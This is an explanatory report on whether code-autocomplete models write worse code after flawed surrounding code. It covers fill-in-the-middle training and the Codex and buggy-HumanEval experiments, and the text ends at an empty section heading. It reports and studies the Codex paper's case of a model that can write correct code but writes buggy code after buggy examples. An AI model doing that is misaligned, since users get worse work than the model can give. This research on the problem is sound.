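# Code autocomplete models and whether their output quality follows the quality of the surrounding code

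## How inline code completion works, and three senses in which a model is like a base model

Inline code completion is an editor feature that suggests code at the cursor while a programmer types. The suggestion appears as dimmed text, which vendors often call ghost text, and the programmer can accept it with one key, usually Tab, or keep typing. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, brought the feature to a wide public in 2021 with GitHub Copilot. Cursor, an AI-focused editor, and JetBrains, a maker of programming editors, offer their own versions. All of them use language models, which are neural networks that predict how a text continues, one small piece (a token) at a time.

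A model that learns to predict code learns from both careful and careless code, so the most likely next line in a careless file may be a careless one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported an early example in Codex, the family of models behind the first Copilot. When the preceding code contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it was able to. This report calls that behaviour quality matching. Codex was trained almost entirely by prediction, while the models in today's completion products have had much more training of other kinds. How much that difference matters depends on what the model receives as input and what its makers have trained it to do.

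### One request, from keystroke to grey text

Suppose a programmer is writing a short Python function that averages a list of numbers. The solid block marks the cursor.

```python
def mean(values):
    """Return the average of values, or 0.0 if there are none."""
    if not values:
        return 0.0
    total = 0.0
    █
    return total / len(values)
```

The code above the cursor is the prefix, the code below it is the suffix, and the missing loop that adds up the numbers is the middle.

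Most keystrokes don't need a new response from the model. *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), a post by Microsoft's VS Code team, describes how Copilot avoids unnecessary requests. The software first checks whether the programmer is typing out a suggestion already on screen, then whether a stored suggestion fits, then whether it can use a request still running from the previous keystroke. It assembles a new prompt, the text sent to the model, only if all three checks fail.

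The prompt holds the prefix, usually the suffix, and often snippets from other files. *The lifecycle of a code AI completion* (Spiess, 2023) describes how Cody, Sourcegraph's coding assistant, searched for these snippets. Cody took a few lines above the cursor, slid a window of similar size over recently viewed files, and ranked the windows by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of elements two sets share divided by the number of distinct elements across both. Copilot did something similar with the files open in other tabs. GitHub found that a very low bar for a match gave the best suggestions, since even a mediocre match was better than none, and that acceptance rose by 5% in relative terms after these snippets were added.

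Both searches select snippets by similarity, and neither description mentions a check on whether the snippet is good code. If our programmer has an old, faulty averaging function open in another tab, it is a strong candidate for the prompt because it looks like the one in progress. The context can therefore contain worse code than the file on the screen.

The model, which for most cloud products runs on a vendor's server, then writes the middle. In this example, a good middle is two lines, `for v in values:` followed by `total += v`. The suffix already contains a return statement. A model given only the prefix would reasonably write the loop and then another return statement, leaving the function with two. Cody's first version had this problem. Spiess reported that, without the suffix, the model would often repeat code already on the next line.

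The model returns raw text, which the tools then edit or filter. Cody trimmed it where the indentation or a syntax parser showed that the block had ended, removed lines that duplicated their neighbours, and marked down candidates with syntax errors. The open-source assistant Continue fixes indentation and occasionally hides a response, often because of extreme repetition. GitHub's *Application card* for inline suggestions also lists filters for harmful content, insecure code and matches with public code. A test of a product therefore measures the model and these filters together, unlike a test of the model alone.

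The programmer can then accept the suggestion with Tab, dismiss it with Escape, accept only the next word or line, or ignore it. Vendors record these choices, which can become training data. Cody's acceptance rate, the share of shown suggestions that users accept, reached as much as 30% in 2023.

### What inline completion is not

The same editor usually offers other kinds of AI help, and evidence about those may not apply to inline completion, which works without a request from the programmer. In a chat panel, the programmer asks for something in words and a model answers. An agent carries out a task by editing files across a project.

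Next-edit suggestions are more closely related to inline completion. They also appear while the programmer types, but they propose changes to existing code, near the cursor or elsewhere in the file. Microsoft's VS Code documentation gives the example of a next-edit suggestion that corrects a condition where the programmer wrote "or" instead of "and". When the surrounding code is flawed, a next-edit suggestion can therefore fix the flaw, while an inline completion can only insert new code that works around it or builds on it.

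Recent terminology obscures the distinction between ghost text and next edits. Since late 2025 the VS Code team has used "inline suggestions" for both, and GitHub's card describes them together. But they remain separate enough that, according to GitHub, switching the ghost text model changes neither the next-edit model nor the chat model. Cursor's Tab feature makes the distinction even less clear. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes it as a system that predicts the programmer's next action anywhere in the codebase, which includes both insertions and edits.

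### The stages of training

Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a network to predict each next token in a large body of text or code by adjusting its weights to make the token that actually comes next more likely. If a file contains a bug, the buggy line is treated as the correct prediction. A base model has had only this training.

Fill-in-the-middle (FIM) is a variant of the same training task. The training software cuts a file into prefix, middle and suffix and moves the middle to the end, so the model learns to write the middle using the text on both sides. Special tokens mark each part, as *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) explains. Adding FIM does not by itself stop a model from being a base model. In *Mellum*, a paper on JetBrains' completion models, Pavlichenko, Garanina and colleagues (2025) applied FIM to half of the files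 during pretraining and released the result as a base model.

After general pretraining, some vendors train the model further on selected code. This step, called mid-training, changes which code the model learns to imitate.

Everything after that counts as post-training, that is, training which aims at a chosen behaviour:

- Supervised fine-tuning shows the model worked examples of the task. For completion, an example might be the `mean` function with its loop missing, and the loop as the answer.
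- Preference tuning uses pairs of outputs for the same context, one better than the other, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse.
- In reinforcement learning the model produces its own outputs, some procedure gives each a score (the reward), and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score can come from a compiler, from another model acting as judge, or from the user's Tab key.

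Chat tuning is post-training that uses such methods to make a model answer instructions in a conversation. Completion tuning uses them to make a model better at completing code at the cursor, without teaching it to converse. Being good at one doesn't make a model good at the other. *The road to better completions*, GitHub's account of its own completion model, reports that newer chat models underperform at FIM, inserting code at the wrong position, repeating the prefix and overwriting the suffix.

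### By training, by interface, by behaviour

An autocomplete model never converses and only continues a document. Calling it a base model for that reason conflates three different claims.

A model is like a base model *by training* if nobody has post-trained it, though for a closed product outsiders depend on the vendor to disclose this. A model is like a base model *by interface* if it receives a document and no instruction, which anyone who can inspect the prompt can check. A model is like a base model *by behaviour* if it continues a document in the same manner, clumsily where the document is clumsy, and only experiments can show whether it does.

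Only one of the first two claims holds for the tuned versions of Mellum, which resemble a base model in their interface but not in their training. They receive code and write the missing piece. The ordinary FIM format has no slot for a request, so *Extending Fill-In-the-Middle with Instructions for Steerable Code Completion* (2025) adds one. Without it, the closest a programmer comes to giving an instruction is writing a comment such as "use recursion", which is part of the document. But JetBrains put these models through supervised fine-tuning and, for some versions, preference tuning.

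To see how behaviour can come apart from interface, put a faulty function above `mean` in the same file:

```python
def add_up(values):
    total = 0.0
    for i in range(1, len(values)):
        total += values[i]
    return total
```

Python counts positions from zero, so this loop skips the first number. A model that behaves like a base model will tend to write the same loop in `mean`. If a vendor had trained the model with a reward for passing tests in files like this one, it could well have learned to start from the first number regardless of the surrounding code. It would still receive the same document, with no instruction, and the programmer would still see its suggestion in grey text.

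GitHub's training has some of this character, but its aims can conflict. GitHub rewards suggestions that compile and use modern APIs (the ready-made functions that code calls to use libraries and services), and it also rewards suggestions that follow the project's style and respect the surrounding context. In a file full of outdated calls, the reward for modern APIs pushes suggestions away from the file's style. GitHub's description doesn't make clear which pressure wins when the surrounding code is wrong.

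An inline completion tool can also give its model instructions that the programmer doesn't see. Sourcegraph's Cody began with Claude Instant, Anthropic's general-purpose chat model, and its prompt explicitly asked the model to complete the following code. Sourcegraph later moved its community users to StarCoder, an open code model with FIM training. The programmer still saw grey text, although the model's training and prompt had both changed. Copilot now falls somewhere in between. The programmer gives no instruction, but GitHub mentions a system prompt, which is standing text from the vendor that enforces content policies and can require a refusal. Since the card covers ghost text and next edits together, it is unclear how much of this applies to the ghost-text model.

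### From Codex to specialised models

Completion models existed before Copilot. Chen and colleagues compared Codex with the largest free model from Tabnine, then a leading autocomplete product, on 164 small programming problems. Tabnine's model solved 2.6% of them with a single attempt and the largest Codex model 28.8%. (That figure is pass@1, the chance that one sampled completion passes all the tests.)

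Codex was a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. It counts as a base model in the sense used here because this further training, which OpenAI called fine-tuning, still consisted of predicting the next token in those files. The Copilot preview of June 2021 and the general release a year later both ran on a descendant of Codex. OpenAI described the production version as distinct from the research models, so results for the research models are only indirect evidence about the early product.

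For its first two years or so, Copilot used only the prefix. In 2023 GitHub announced that it had added FIM, and that in controlled comparisons users accepted 10% more of the completions they saw. Much research continued to use the prefix alone, partly because this is simpler to run. *Green AI* (2026), a study of the energy code completion uses, still treats left-to-right continuation and FIM as the two main categories of the task, and says that FIM better reflects how people edit in modern editors. Many of the experiments on flawed context give the model only the prefix, so they match the 2021 Copilot more closely than later versions.

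By 2025 the leading products had moved well away from plain prediction. In August, GitHub announced a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that it had refined with reinforcement learning to make suggestions more relevant (*Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model*, 2025). In September, Jain reported that Cursor was training Tab several times a day on users' acceptances and rejections. In October, the *Mellum* paper described a model with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) built only for completion.

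Copilot's models have changed quickly, so a test from 2022 and one from 2026 are in effect tests of different systems. According to *GPT-4.1 deprecated* (2026), GitHub retired GPT-4.1 from all of Copilot, including code completions, on June 1, 2026. GitHub suggests GPT-5.5 as the replacement throughout Copilot and does not name a separate successor for ghost text. It says only that inline suggestions in editors use "fine-tuned language models specialized for the task".

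### The question

Does quality matching, which researchers have found in base models, hold for these products?

Microsoft's advice to VS Code users warns that suggestions "can repeat mistakes in surrounding code as well as useful patterns", but gives no measurements. The warning is also narrower than a claim of quality matching, since a model might repeat a mistake only because it is unable to do better.

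To show quality matching in the `mean` example, an experimenter would have to find that the model writes the correct loop when `add_up` is correct and the faulty loop when `add_up` is faulty. A model that gets the loop wrong in both files is merely weak. The change must also make the code worse, not just different in style. A model that copies a project's indentation or naming habits is doing what its users want and what GitHub rewards.

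The word "flawed" raises a further difficulty, because a bug above the cursor can make the right completion hard to define. If `mean` had set `total` to 1.0 by mistake, the ordinary loop would give a wrong average, and only a completion that compensated for the error would pass a test. A model can fail such a test even when it writes the same loop it would have written in clean code.

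## What the fill-in-the-middle objective predicts about flawed surrounding code

A model trained to fill gaps learns to reproduce what programmers wrote between a given prefix and suffix. If programmers who leave bugs in the surrounding code also tend to leave them in the gap, training favours completions that match the quality of that code. A short calculation shows how large this effect could be, but it depends on assumptions about real files and models. Flawed context can also make a completion worse for reasons other than imitation.

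### How the training task works

Bavarian, Jun and colleagues (2022), a team at OpenAI, set out the standard method in *Efficient Training of Language Models to Fill in the Middle*. The training software rearranges only a share of the files, called the FIM rate, and picks those files and the two cutting points in each at random. An extra marker token after the middle shows where it stops. The prefix (P), middle (M) and suffix (S) can come in either of two orders:

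- P-S-M: prefix, suffix, middle.
- S-P-M: suffix, prefix, middle.

For the `mean` function, a P-S-M example would contain everything down to `total = 0.0`, then the return line, then the two-line loop. The network processes this left to right like any other text, so its design doesn't need to change.

For each token, training applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token actually in the file. Added up over the middle, the penalty is

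$$-\log p(M \mid P, S)$$

This is zero if the model was certain of the real middle, and it grows as the model's probability for that middle falls. Bavarian and colleagues kept the penalties for the other two parts as well, so the full loss for one file in P-S-M order is

$$-\log p(P) - \log p(S \mid P) - \log p(M \mid P, S)$$

The last term trains completion. The team's early experiments suggested that keeping the other terms was crucial to preserving ordinary left-to-right ability.

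The choice of order is mostly an engineering matter. With S-P-M, a new keystroke extends the prefix, and the computation already done for the suffix can be reused. Bavarian and colleagues also found S-P-M slightly more accurate, as did *Seed-Coder* (2025), a report on a later code model. In either order, the model estimates the probability of the middle given the code on both sides, so the order alone gives no reason to expect more or less quality matching.

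### Whether FIM changes ordinary code writing

How far the prefix-only experiments on flawed context apply to FIM models depends partly on whether FIM training changes how a model writes ordinary left-to-right code.

Bavarian and colleagues reported that training a model to fill in the middle (FIM) does not harm its ordinary left-to-right prediction, a result they called "FIM-for-free". They trained models of eight sizes, from 50 million to 6.9 billion parameters, once with FIM applied to 50% of the training data and once without it. The paired models did equally well at left-to-right prediction and on HumanEval, the programming problems from the Codex paper. Applying FIM to up to 90% of the data did no visible harm, but ordinary prediction suffered at 100%.

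Later work mostly found that FIM training slightly lowered performance. In *SantaCoder* (2023), a FIM model with 1.1 billion parameters scored 2 to 4 points lower on HumanEval than its counterpart trained without FIM when each had 100 attempts per problem. *CodeGen2* (2023) tried to reproduce FIM training with no drop in performance, but its model lost about one point of pass@1. *Code Llama* (2023) found no increase in prediction loss, but average scores on coding problems still fell by 0.6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.1 points for a 13-billion one. Comparing losses alone can therefore miss a small drop in how often the code works.

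Ordinary completion suffered more at higher FIM rates. In tests for *DeepSeek-Coder* (2024), a rate of 100% gave the best infilling and the weakest ordinary completion, and the developers settled on 50%. In *Structure-Aware Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining for Code* (2025), Gong, Cheung and colleagues used a rate of 70%, and pass@1 on a stricter version of HumanEval fell from 15.9% to 11.6%. The loss disappeared when they mostly cut out complete units of syntax, such as a whole expression or block, rather than cutting at random characters. *State-of-the-art Small Language Coder Model* (2025) found little difference between rates of 15% and 30% and settled on 25%.

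At the FIM rates developers usually choose, then, a FIM model is still mostly an ordinary predictor of code, so findings from prefix-only models are relevant to it, although they don't capture the suffix's effect.

### From imitation to quality matching

The loss doesn't measure whether the middle works. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training files, bugs included. *Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger language models do worse, explains Codex's behaviour as "Unwanted Imitation", since a model that predicts bugs after buggy code may be imitating its training data better.

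Treating the file's quality as a hidden variable, q, makes the argument exact. The model can only infer q from the code.

$$p(M \mid P, S) = \sum_q p(M \mid P, S, q)\; p(q \mid P, S)$$

The first factor describes what an author of a given quality would write in this gap. The second is the probability that the file has that quality, given the code on the screen. A flaw near the cursor changes the second factor, even if the flaw is unrelated to the missing lines.

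Hypothetical numbers can illustrate the size of the effect. Out of 100 files, 20 are careless and 80 are careful. The missing middle contains a bug in 30% of the careless files and 5% of the careful ones, so 6 + 4 = 10 of the 100 middles are buggy, or 10%.

Suppose a flaw appears in 40% of careless files and 10% of careful ones. Eight careless files and eight careful files then contain it, so a file with the flaw has a 50% chance of being careless, up from 20%, and its expected bug rate rises to 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 5% = 17.5%. For the 84 files without the flaw, the expected bug rate is about 8.6%.

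An ideal predictor concentrates bugs in the files that already look bad without adding to the total, which is still 10 buggy middles in 100 files. A model could therefore score well on average while giving considerably worse completions to people with messy code.

Cleaner training data reduces this effect without removing it. *DeepSeek-Coder*, for example, describes using a compiler, a quality model and a set of rules to filter out code with syntax errors, poor readability or low modularity. If a filter removed half of the careless files in the invented example, the expected bug rate would fall to about 13.3% after the flaw and 6.9% without it, so the flawed context would still get nearly twice as many bugs. Closing the gap would require training that scores the middle on something other than its resemblance to the original file, which post-training can do.

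The calculation makes two strong assumptions, that the flaw and the bug are unrelated once the file's quality is known and that the model recognises the flaw, which a small model might not. It also describes probabilities, while a programmer sees one suggestion. If the software always chooses the most likely continuation, the programmer never sees a buggy loop with a probability of 17.5% when a correct one has 82.5%. The flaw changes the suggestion only where the two probabilities are close enough for it to reverse their order. If the software samples from the model's probabilities instead, the flaw changes how often the bug appears in every case. The same model could therefore look robust or fragile depending on how an experimenter generates its completions.

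### What the suffix adds

Bavarian and colleagues found that their models predicted the middle with lower loss when given the suffix. This shows that the models used the suffix, but not which information they took from it. The suffix carries information about both the author and the task, and when the context is flawed, the first can favor flawed code while the second favors correct code.

The suffix gives the model more evidence about the author, which can strengthen or weaken quality matching. Suppose the prefix contains the flaw from the invented example, and a second, equally telling flaw appears below the cursor. The careless share rises from 50% to 80%, and the expected bug rate rises from 17.5% to 25%. If the suffix lacks the second flaw, the careless share falls from 50% to 40%, and the expected bug rate falls from 17.5% to 15%.

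The suffix can also reveal what the missing code has to do. Suppose the programmer has already written a test below `mean`:

```python
assert mean([2, 4]) == 3
```

A loop that skips the first number would return 2, and the test would fail. If programmers usually run their tests before publishing code, few training files will contain both this test and the faulty loop. The test would then lower the bug rate for both careful and careless authors, which is the first factor in the formula. If it cut the invented rates to 10% for careless files and 2% for careful ones, the expected rate after a flaw in the prefix would be 6%, lower than the 10% expected with no evidence about the file.

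The model can benefit from the test only if it infers what the test implies without running it. Even joining the prefix to the suffix can be difficult. Bavarian and colleagues described samples that began plausibly but ran out of space before connecting with the suffix.

Code that calls the function can be less helpful than a test. Suppose the cursor is inside `add_up`, the function whose loop skipped the first number, and someone has worked around the bug further down by writing `total = add_up(values) + values[0]`. The total is now right only if the loop stays faulty, because a correct loop would count the first number twice. The suffix shows the behaviour that the rest of the file depends on, which isn't always what its author would have wanted.

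An experiment that shows a model only the prefix leaves out the code after the cursor. It could therefore overstate quality matching in a file with good tests after the cursor, or understate it in a file where the code after the cursor is as carelessly written as the code before it.

### Four kinds of quality

The single variable q hides differences that matter when judging a completion.

*Correctness* is whether the code does what its author intended. The loop in `add_up` is incorrect, and hardly any user would want the model to reproduce the error.

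*Security* is whether the code withstands deliberate misuse. A program that pastes a visitor's text unchecked into a database command may pass every ordinary test and still let an attacker read the database. If most authors write an operation insecurely, the model will tend to do so even in clean files, so flaws in the surrounding code can make little difference.

*Style* covers naming, layout and habits of expression, where users usually welcome a match.

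*Informativeness* is how much the code reveals about the missing part. Renaming `mean` to `f` and `values` to `x` and deleting the description wouldn't change how the function runs, but a model or a human colleague would find it harder to guess what belongs in the gap. The resulting drop in accuracy would come from lost information, not from quality matching.

Outward signs of code quality can mislead. *SantaCoder* describes a model trained only on files from projects with at least five stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. The developers expected popular projects to hold better code, but the resulting model was worse at both writing functions and filling gaps. The filter had removed over 60% of the data, but the scores diverged early in training, so the developers concluded that the smaller quantity was not the only reason. A filter for well-commented files gave small gains on some tests.

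### Three reasons for a bad completion

One possible explanation for why a model writes bad code after bad context is the hidden-quality argument, in which the model infers a careless author and writes as that author would, although it could do better. The model may infer only a specific habit, such as starting every loop at 1, and repeat that mistake, but a broader inference about the author would also make unrelated mistakes more likely.

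Another explanation is that the existing code forces the error. *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) studies completion from partial code that may contain bugs, which it describes as common while someone is still typing. The version of `mean` that starts `total` at 1.0 is such a case. The model cannot change the 1.0. It could still succeed by first resetting `total` to zero, but it would seldom have seen such an odd line in training. The model may therefore fail because it cannot edit the existing code, or because it does not spot the bug, without inferring anything about whoever wrote the code.

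The third explanation is that the model performs worse on unfamiliar input. Bavarian and colleagues tested a model trained on FIM examples only in S-P-M order. It filled 58.6% of single-line gaps correctly in that order, but only 2.3% in P-S-M order. The surrounding code was the same in both tests, so its quality can't explain the drop.

Chen and colleagues considered this possibility for Codex and thought it unlikely to matter much. Plenty of public code is poor, and they had chosen common bugs, such as off-by-one loops and single-character errors. If Codex had seen many such bugs in training, they should not have disrupted its output.

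That is a reasonable reply, but a milder form of confusion is still possible. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) found that language models, then much simpler than today's, gave buggy code significantly lower probability than other code, and that the difference shrank once programmers had fixed the bug. Buggy input is therefore somewhat unusual input. Unfinished edits can also make the input unfamiliar. Gong and colleagues found that 98.2% of the GitHub code in their training set was syntactically valid, whereas a file being edited often isn't.

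Statistics from existing files cannot distinguish between these explanations. Ding, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *A Static Evaluation of Code Completion by Large Language Models*, collected 100,000 Python functions from public projects and removed their bodies. They gave CodeGen models, which write from left to right, everything above the gap, then ran a checker that finds certain errors without executing the code. When the context already used an undefined name, 26% of one model's completions introduced another such error, about eight times the rate after other contexts. The largest ratio, over 200, was for text templates with nothing to fill in, which are harmless.

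The hidden-quality argument predicts this pattern, but other explanations fit it too. If the file calls an undefined helper function, the model may call the same helper simply because it seems to be available. About three quarters of the completions with an undefined name followed a context that had none, so bad context accounts for only part of the problem.

A better experiment would change one thing at a time in a file where the model normally writes the correct loop. The table shows what each explanation predicts.

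| Change to the file | Careless author inferred | Error forced by existing code | Confusion by unusual input |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common bug in a function that `mean` doesn't use | More bugs in the loop | No change | More errors, if the bug makes the file unusual |
| Correct but equally improbable code in the same place | Little change | No change | More errors |
| `total` starts at 1.0 just above the cursor | A faulty loop, which also fails in the clean file | An ordinary loop, which works in the clean file | Damaged code, which also fails in the clean file |

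Comparing the first two changes separates imitation from confusion. To make the comparison fair, the experimenter would use the model's probabilities to choose correct code that is as improbable as the bug. The match can't be perfect, because odd but correct code may also suggest a careless author.

With the third change, the experimenter would copy the model's completion back into the original file and run the tests there. If the tests pass, the model wrote good code and the line above it caused the earlier failure.

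## Experiments that plant bugs in the code before the cursor

The most direct way to test for quality matching is to plant a bug in a prompt and compare what the model writes with and without it. In one of the two best-known experiments, OpenAI's 2021 test of Codex, the bugs were in finished functions that the new code didn't need. In the other, a 2023 study from a team mostly at Amazon Web Services, the bug was in the function that the model had to finish, where the existing code can force an error.

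Both experiments are now dated, because they used models that are several generations old and that saw only the code before the cursor.

### Three buggy examples and a new function

Chen and colleagues used 158 HumanEval problems, each with a description of a function, a reference solution and tests. For 30 of them, they also wrote a solution with a subtle bug. Each prompt contained three solved problems drawn at random from those 30, followed by the description of a new function for Codex to write. The three solutions were all correct in the clean version of a prompt and all buggy in the other. The first two examples in one prompt were a function that rounds a number to the nearest integer and one that checks whether a bank balance ever falls below zero. The team also ran the problems with no examples, and with an added comment instructing the model to write correct code even if the previous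 code contained bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples than after the correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The comment helped a little but did not close the gap. Chen and colleagues plotted these results as curves without stating the size of the gap, so the experiment gives no figure that could be applied to another model.

A strength of the design is that the new function doesn't depend on the three above it and the tests check only the new function, so the planted bugs cannot make a correct solution fail. If Codex solves a problem after clean examples but fails it after buggy ones, the examples must have changed what it wrote.

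The comparison still mixes two effects. Codex also did worse with no examples in the prompt than with correct ones, so part of the gap between clean and buggy prompts is the loss of help from correct examples, and only the rest is harm from the bugs. Only that harm would give a programmer worse suggestions in a messy file than in an empty one.

Pass rates also can't show whether Codex picked up one specific habit from the examples or wrote generally careless code.

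### What the Codex team meant by misalignment

Chen and colleagues used the result to argue that Codex was misaligned, which they distinguished from being incompetent. An incompetent system cannot do the task. A misaligned one can do it and does something else. Their more precise version is a sufficient condition, and it applies when a model outputs B although the user would prefer A, and

- the model is capable of outputting A, and
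- the model is capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Here, a model is "capable" of anything it can do with a better prompt, or after fine-tuning on far less data than the original training used, as long as the technique draws on an existing ability rather than adding a new one.

The experiment supports the first condition, since Codex wrote better code when the examples were good. The second condition rests on Chen and colleagues' untested assumption that a little fine-tuning would teach the model to detect the instruction to write correct code. Quality matching is a weaker claim that doesn't need this assumption, because it doesn't require the model to detect what the user wants.

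If the buggy prompts merely confused Codex because they were unusual, then it was not capable of writing good code after them. The first condition would not be met, and the failure would be one of robustness. The team answers that such bugs are common in public code, which is plausible, but the experiment did not test this answer with prompts containing correct but equally unusual code.

Chen and colleagues predicted that the same behaviour would extend well beyond bugs, with the model continuing insecure code with insecure code and confused code with confused code. They also expected it to introduce some flaws even after fairly good input. The remedies they proposed all involved training. One was to label the training files by quality and then ask for the "high quality" label when using the model. Another was reinforcement learning from human judgements of whether the code was correct and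 helpful, which is similar to some of what vendors do now.

### One reversed operator in an unfinished function

In *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023), Tuan Dinh, Jinman Zhao and colleagues put the bug in the unfinished function itself. An unfinished program can't strictly be buggy, because the rest of it might still correct the problem, so they defined a "potential bug" relative to a completion that works. Suppose a prefix $s$ followed by a completion $c$ meets the function's description. A small edit that turns $s$ into $s'$ is a potential bug if $s'$ followed by the same $c$ no longer meets it.

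They built two datasets around this definition. For buggy-HumanEval, they took the correct solutions to HumanEval problems and reversed one operator at a time, for example turning `+` into `-`, or `<` into `>=`. They kept an altered program only if it failed a test, then cut it at every possible point from the altered line onwards, with each cut making a separate case. This produced 1,896 cases from 107 problems. Long solutions with many operators produced far more cases than short ones (a single problem accounts for 180), so the team averaged scores within each problem before averaging across problems.

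The second dataset, buggy-FixEval, uses mistakes that people made. It comes from entries to online programming contests, where the same user often submitted a rejected program and then an accepted one. Dinh and colleagues kept pairs whose first halves differed by fewer than 20 characters, so that the difference was likely to be a fix and not a rewrite. They then removed 200 unsuitable pairs by hand, which left 292. In one of these, the task is to form a plural by adding "es" to words that end in "s" and "s" to all others. The rejected program compared the word's last letter with the variable `s`, which held the whole word, instead of with the letter "s".

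The main tests used two sizes each of CodeGen and InCoder. InCoder was trained to fill gaps using the code on both sides, so it could have used the code after the cut. For plain completion, however, the team gave it only the description and the code before the cut, the same input CodeGen received.

The scores below are pass@1, in percent, for the larger model of each pair. The last two rows involve repairs.

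| What the model received | CodeGen-2B, buggy-HumanEval | CodeGen-2B, buggy-FixEval | InCoder-6B, buggy-HumanEval | InCoder-6B, buggy-FixEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prefix | 54.9 | 37.8 | 50.6 | 32.3 |
| Buggy prefix | 3.1 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Partial code removed | 9.3 | 8.6 | 6.9 | 6.4 |
| Buggy prefix, suspect line rewritten first | 24.9 | 7.2 | 16.4 | 5.1 |
| Buggy prefix, finished program repaired afterwards | 23.6 | 4.7 | 25.2 | 3.0 |

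CodeGen-2B solved 54.9% of the problems when the partial code was clean and 3.1% when it contained a bug. Some of that fall reflects the loss of a good start, since clean partial code gives away part of the solution. The model's score without any partial code is therefore a more useful comparison. Given only the description and the function's header, it solved 9.3% of the problems, three times as many as with the buggy code. On average, a programmer who had one operator wrong would have got better results by deleting the draft before asking for a completion.

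Dinh and colleagues thought that a model should treat partial code as a hint and, at worst, discard it, so that its score never falls below its score without partial code. That standard is hard to meet for a model that can only insert text. In Python, the model could write the whole function again below the faulty one, because a second definition of a function replaces the first. But programmers hardly ever leave both definitions in a file, so a model trained on their files will hardly ever propose a second one, and few users would accept the suggestion.

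### Repairs that also damage good code

The team tried three ways around the problem, none of which retrained the completion model. Deleting the partial code was the simplest.

Another approach was to rewrite the suspicious line before completing the code. To find that line, the software compared the probability a language model gave each token in the draft with the probability of the token the model considered most likely there. It selected the line containing the token with the largest difference, and InCoder-6B wrote a replacement. This search found the altered line about 82% of the time on buggy-HumanEval and the first line that differed about 53% of the time on buggy-FixEval.

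The remaining method let the model complete the buggy draft and then passed the finished program to RealiT, a program-repair model. RealiT specialises in fixing wrong operators and misused variables, so it suits the artificial bugs particularly well.

On those artificial bugs, the best repair raised CodeGen-2B's score to 24.9%, still 30 points below its score on clean prefixes. On the human mistakes, neither repair model beat simple deletion, which reached only 8.6%, compared with 37.8% for clean code. Repairs suited to one reversed operator evidently don't work as well on the errors people make, which can involve several places in the code and may be mixed with harmless changes.

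The repairs also lowered scores on clean prefixes. On buggy-HumanEval, rewriting the suspect line before completion lowered CodeGen-2B's score from 54.9% to 49.6%, and repairing the finished program lowered it to 27.7%. An autocomplete product would have to either intervene or not before anyone knows whether the code has a bug, and most of the time it may not have one.

### Putting the completions back into clean code

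Quality matching does not explain the whole fall to 3.1%, because some of the failures were nearly unavoidable when the model could not change the faulty line. The standard gap-filling prompt in *From Completion to Editing* (2026) includes an instruction not to modify any existing code. The paper's alternative is to train models to search and replace.

One of the problems in buggy-HumanEval shows how much depends on where the cursor is. The function has to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. It compares every position with every other position and must avoid comparing a number with itself. With the names shortened, the altered draft looks like this:

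```python
for i, a in enumerate(numbers):
    for j, b in enumerate(numbers):
        if i == j:          # the correct program has !=
            █
```

CodeGen-2B still completed this version correctly. It wrote `continue`, which skips to the next pair, and put the comparison below the condition, where it runs only for different positions. The result is arguably as clear as the original.

In another case the draft ran one line further and already calculated the distance between the two numbers inside the faulty condition. The model usually completed it by returning true if the distance was below the threshold, which is correct in the clean program. In the altered program, this code compares each number with itself, finds a distance of zero and returns true for almost any list. Across the dataset, CodeGen-2B also did relatively well when the bug was on or near the last line of the draft,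 where more of the program's structure was still undecided.

To separate the two causes, Dinh and colleagues took the completions that CodeGen-2B had written after buggy prefixes, attached them to the clean prefixes and reran the tests. On buggy-HumanEval, 40.8% passed.

The planted operator lowered the score by 51.8 points, from 54.9% to 3.1%. Moving the completions back into clean code recovered 37.7 of those points. The remaining 14.1 points, a little over a quarter of the drop, came from the completions themselves being worse, at least when judged as part of the clean program. The proportion is almost the same for the smaller CodeGen model, which scored 43.0% on clean prefixes, 0.7% on buggy ones, and 31.6% after its completions were moved into clean code.

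Quality matching does not account for all of those 14 points. A completion that correctly compensates for a reversed operator in the buggy prefix is wrong after the clean prefix, so this check counts it as a loss. Failed attempts to compensate would also count as losses, as would errors from plain confusion.

The individual outputs also suggest that CodeGen wasn't matching the quality of its context. In 90% of the failing cases, its most common completion was identical for the clean and the buggy prefix, whereas a model that matched its context would have produced something worse after the buggy one. Dinh and colleagues therefore described the problem as insensitivity. Confusion by unusual input doesn't explain these cases well either. The reversed operators were improbable enough that a language model's probabilities identified the buggy line four times in five, yet the most common completion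 stayed the same.

This is consistent with the Codex result. One reversed operator is weak evidence of a careless author, so a model could ignore it and still respond to three buggy functions in a row, which are much stronger evidence.

In buggy-FixEval, which uses contest programs, Dinh and colleagues moved CodeGen-2B's completions from the rejected drafts to the accepted ones. Only 4.6% passed, compared with 4.3% before the move. They took this exchange and the one on buggy-HumanEval as evidence that the model fails to react to the change in the prefix. That explanation fits buggy-HumanEval but is hard to reconcile with buggy-FixEval, where the model wrote working completions for 37.8% of the accepted drafts. If it had written the same completions after the rejected drafts, many more should have passed when moved to the accepted ones.

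Realistic mistakes may make the completion itself worse, or the two drafts may not always fit the same continuation. The drafts are the first halves of separate programs, which can break off at slightly different points or use different variable names, so a completion written for one may fail when attached to the other for reasons unrelated to quality. The published scores aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, so the stronger evidence that completions are insensitive to bugs covers only one kind of artificial bug.

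### Flawed code elsewhere in the project

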